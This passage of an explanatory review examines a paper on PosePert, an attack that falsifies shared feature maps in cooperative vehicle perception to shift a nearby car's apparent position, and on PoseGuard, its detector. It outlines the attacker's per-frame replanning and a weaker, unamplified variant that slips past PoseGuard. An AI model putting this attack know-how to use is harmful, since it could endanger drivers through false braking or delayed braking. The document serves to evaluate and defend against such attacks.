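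Even the stricter test is a poor measure of very small shifts. As the geometry table shows, a box that hasn't moved already has an IoU above 0.5 with a target box half a metre away. Most of the shifts in this test were larger, between 0.5 and 2 m, and the average IoU before the attack was about 0.3. The results therefore show that PosePert can move a box by a metre or so, but not how precisely it controls the half-metre shifts used in the driving tests.

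### Replanning as traffic moves

The attacker also has to choose which car to shift and in which direction. It looks for a car close to the victim, usually in an adjacent lane, where a small sideways movement could pass for the start of a lane change. It then repeats four steps in every frame:

1. It updates the positions of the surrounding cars from its own sensors.
2. It predicts their movements with a predictor of its own, because it doesn't know which one the victim uses.
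3. It adjusts the remaining false positions to bring the target's predicted path as close as possible to the victim's, within the 0.5 m limit.
4. It sends the altered feature map for the current frame.

The attacker can't revise a message it has already sent, so each new plan covers only the remaining frames. Replanning lets the attacker respond when a car turns unexpectedly or the previous shift didn't work as intended.

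In the main tests, the attack lasted only three frames. Zhang and colleagues compared an attacker that can compute gradients through the victim's predictor with one that can only query it and observe the results. In a third test, the attacker optimised its plan on the predictor GRIP++ while the victim used Trajectron++. This test comes closest to their threat model, in which the attacker knows the perception model but not the software that runs after it.

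### Predicted danger in recorded traffic

A case counted as dangerous if the shifted car's predicted path came within 3 m of the victim, close enough to trigger emergency braking in common driving software. The last two columns give the share of attacks flagged when each defence also flags 5% of normal cases:

| Fusion model and data | Dangerous, gradients | Dangerous, queries only | Dangerous, different predictor | Best older defence | PoseGuard |
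|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttFusion, OPV2V | 24.5% | 18.8% | 50.0% | 11.0–13.1% | 80.0–83.8% |
| V2VNet, OPV2V | 46.1% | 28.4% | 38.2% | 8.2–8.5% | 57.6–58.6% |
| CoBEVT, OPV2V | 38.2% | 23.5% | 45.9% | 7.0–7.5% | 76.0–77.0% |
| AttFusion, V2X-Real | 11.1% | 6.7% | 9.1% | 5.5–6.5% | 48.9–53.3% |

On OPV2V, 25% to 50% of cases became dangerous when the attacker had gradients from the victim's predictor or a substitute, and 19% to 28% when it could only send queries. The abstract reports unsafe behaviour such as hard braking in up to 50% of scenarios, but in this test the victim's car followed its recorded path and never braked. The 50% figure therefore measures how often the predictions should cause braking.

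The rates may be higher with Trajectron++ because it is a less accurate predictor, not because the attacker benefits from knowing less. Its average error without an attack was 1.9 m, compared with 0.7 m for GRIP++, and Zhang and colleagues say that it amplifies noise in the observed path. They don't report how many cases were dangerous before the attack, so some of the 50% could come from the predictor's ordinary mistakes.

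The 102 OPV2V cases come from only 13 scenarios. They also favour the attacker, because the researchers chose cases in which the target was moving and would be within 8 m of the victim about a second after the attack. The rates therefore apply to traffic where a suitable car is already nearby, and do not measure how often that happens on an ordinary drive.

The V2X-Real percentages correspond to three to five dangerous cases out of about 45. The lower rate doesn't necessarily mean that the attack is weaker on real data. The attack reduced the closest predicted distance by a similar amount on both datasets, by 0.2 to 0.9 m on OPV2V and 0.4 to 0.7 m on V2X-Real. But without an attack, that distance averaged about 7 m on V2X-Real and 4.6 m on OPV2V, so fewer V2X-Real cases fell below the 3 m threshold.

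A large prediction error isn't enough for the attack to succeed. In one failed case, the predicted path was wrong by an average of 6.6 m but curved away from the victim. In another, the target was crossing at a right angle, and a small shift couldn't redirect its path towards the victim. In a third, the tracker absorbed almost all of the shift.

The paper's figures for prediction error are also inconsistent. The results table gives an average of more than 9 m for the attacker with gradients on OPV2V, while the text gives a median of about 9 m for the attacker's ideal plan and 3 m for what the attack achieved. A few extreme cases could have raised the average, or the table may list the ideal plan. The distance to the victim better indicates the danger.

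### When the victim can react

Zhang and colleagues then ran the attack in a closed loop in the CARLA simulator, so each of the victim's reactions changed what it sensed next. The victim ran perception, tracking and prediction, and used adaptive cruise control to keep its distance from the car ahead.

In the move-in test, the attacker made a car in the next lane appear to be in the victim's lane. The victim braked on a clear road in 9 of 12 cases, losing an average of 11.7 km/h within a second. This deceleration, about 3.3 m/s², is firm but well short of emergency braking. In the worst case, the victim slowed from at least 22 km/h to 6.5 km/h.

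The move-out test used a stopped car that slightly blocked the victim's lane. Shifting the car out of the lane in the victim's view delayed braking in 4 of 10 cases. The time left before a collision fell from 2.6 seconds to below 1.5, and in the worst case to 0.1 seconds. The paper's appendix shows two collisions, at 13.5 and 12.3 km/h.

With so few runs, the rates are very uncertain. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 43% to 95% for braking and 12% to 74% for delayed braking. The victim also didn't always brake when the researchers repeated a run on a road where the attack had seemed likely to work.

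The simulation had only two connected vehicles, the victim and the attacker. This made the attack easier, because no benign vehicle contributed features showing the car in its true place. The effect may have been small, since benign vehicles within 10 m of the target lowered the average IoU with the attacker's chosen place only from 0.63 to 0.60 in single-frame tests. However, those tests measured the position of one box and did not test whether the victim brakes.

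Ordinary driving margins stopped some of the attacks. In one failed move-in case, the false car was far enough ahead that the cruise control didn't treat it as a hazard. In a failed move-out case, the attacker altered only every other frame, so the stopped car reappeared in its true place in the frames between.

### What mixed fleets change

The PosePert attack transferred between backbones through HEAL, the feature-translation system, and did better against a different backbone than against the attacker's own. The second backbone may simply be easier to attack, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of transfer. The researchers would also have to train an attack on the second backbone and test it there. HEAL can connect four types of backbone, so most combinations remain untested. The experiment measured only the position of a single box, so it isn't known how often a mixed fleet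 would brake. The tables of defence results don't include HEAL.

### Checking the cars that matter

PoseGuard, the defence in the same paper, examines only objects that could affect the victim's driving. It has three stages:

1. It picks out objects whose predicted paths come close to the victim's planned path. One way to do this is to move a box by about 0.5 m and see whether the driving decision changes.
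2. For each of these objects, it compares the box from the merged data with the box that the victim detects by itself, looking for disagreement.
3. It measures the difference between the sender's features and the victim's own inside the object's box.

The last stage avoids the dilution that makes LUCIA's whole-map distance insensitive to a small change, and the check takes less than 5 milliseconds.

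The abstract gives PoseGuard's detection rate as 80%, compared with 11% for the best existing method. These figures match a single row of the results, for AttFusion on OPV2V when the attacker has gradients, where CAD is the best of the older defences. The 80% is near the top of PoseGuard's range across the three OPV2V models, which is 58% to 84%. On V2X-Real, PoseGuard detected only 49% to 53%. The paper also reports that existing defences catch fewer than 13%, although the highest figure in its table is 13.1%.

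It did better in the single-frame tests. The driving tests use smaller shifts, some less than one 0.4 m cell, and these barely change where the features appear. In the closed-loop simulation, PoseGuard flagged the attack in all 22 runs, including those where the attack failed.

The comparison with other defences uses only the third stage and assumes that the first two have already selected the right object. This may overstate how well the complete system works. For example, if the second stage treated two boxes with an IoU above 0.5 as agreeing, a half-metre shift would pass as normal and never reach the third stage.

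### Giving up strength to avoid detection

PoseGuard mainly detects the amplification, so an attacker can avoid it by leaving the features at normal strength. The single-frame tests include a version with neither amplification nor PertNet's correction:

| Fusion model and data | Full attack: succeeded | Full attack: flagged | Synthetic scan only: succeeded | Synthetic scan only: flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
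| AttFusion, OPV2V | 75.0% | 96.0% | 41.7% | 9.3% |
| V2VNet, OPV2V | 94.0% | 99.3% | 67.7% | 15.0% |
| CoBEVT, OPV2V | 93.3% | 98.0% | 62.0% | 10.0% |
| AttFusion, V2X-Real | 76.0% | 80.5% | 58.0% | 9.0% |

Using only the synthetic scan lowers the attacker's success rate by 18 to 33 percentage points, but PoseGuard then detects attacks at a rate only slightly above its 5% false alarm rate. If PoseGuard flags successful and failed attempts equally often, about 58% of these attacks on V2VNet succeed unnoticed, compared with fewer than 1% of full attacks. An attacker that knows about PoseGuard would therefore choose the weaker version. The driving tests didn't include that version, so it is unclear how often it would make the victim brake. Zhang and colleagues say PoseGuard limits what the attacker can achieve but isn't guaranteed to stop the attack.

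A 5% false positive rate is also high, since a single object that always reached the third stage would cause a false alarm every two seconds on average. The earlier stages should reduce the number of objects checked, but the paper doesn't measure the alarm rate of all three stages together.

Zhang and colleagues leave the response to an alarm for later work, but mention that the victim could use only its own detections. That should be fairly safe against PosePert, because its targets are close to the victim and usually in plain view. The victim could go further and ignore shared data about any object it sees well enough by itself, which would keep the attack from shifting its usual targets. But it would first have to judge reliably where its own view is good enough, and Zhang and colleagues consider doing this without losing the hidden objects that sharing is meant to reveal an open problem.
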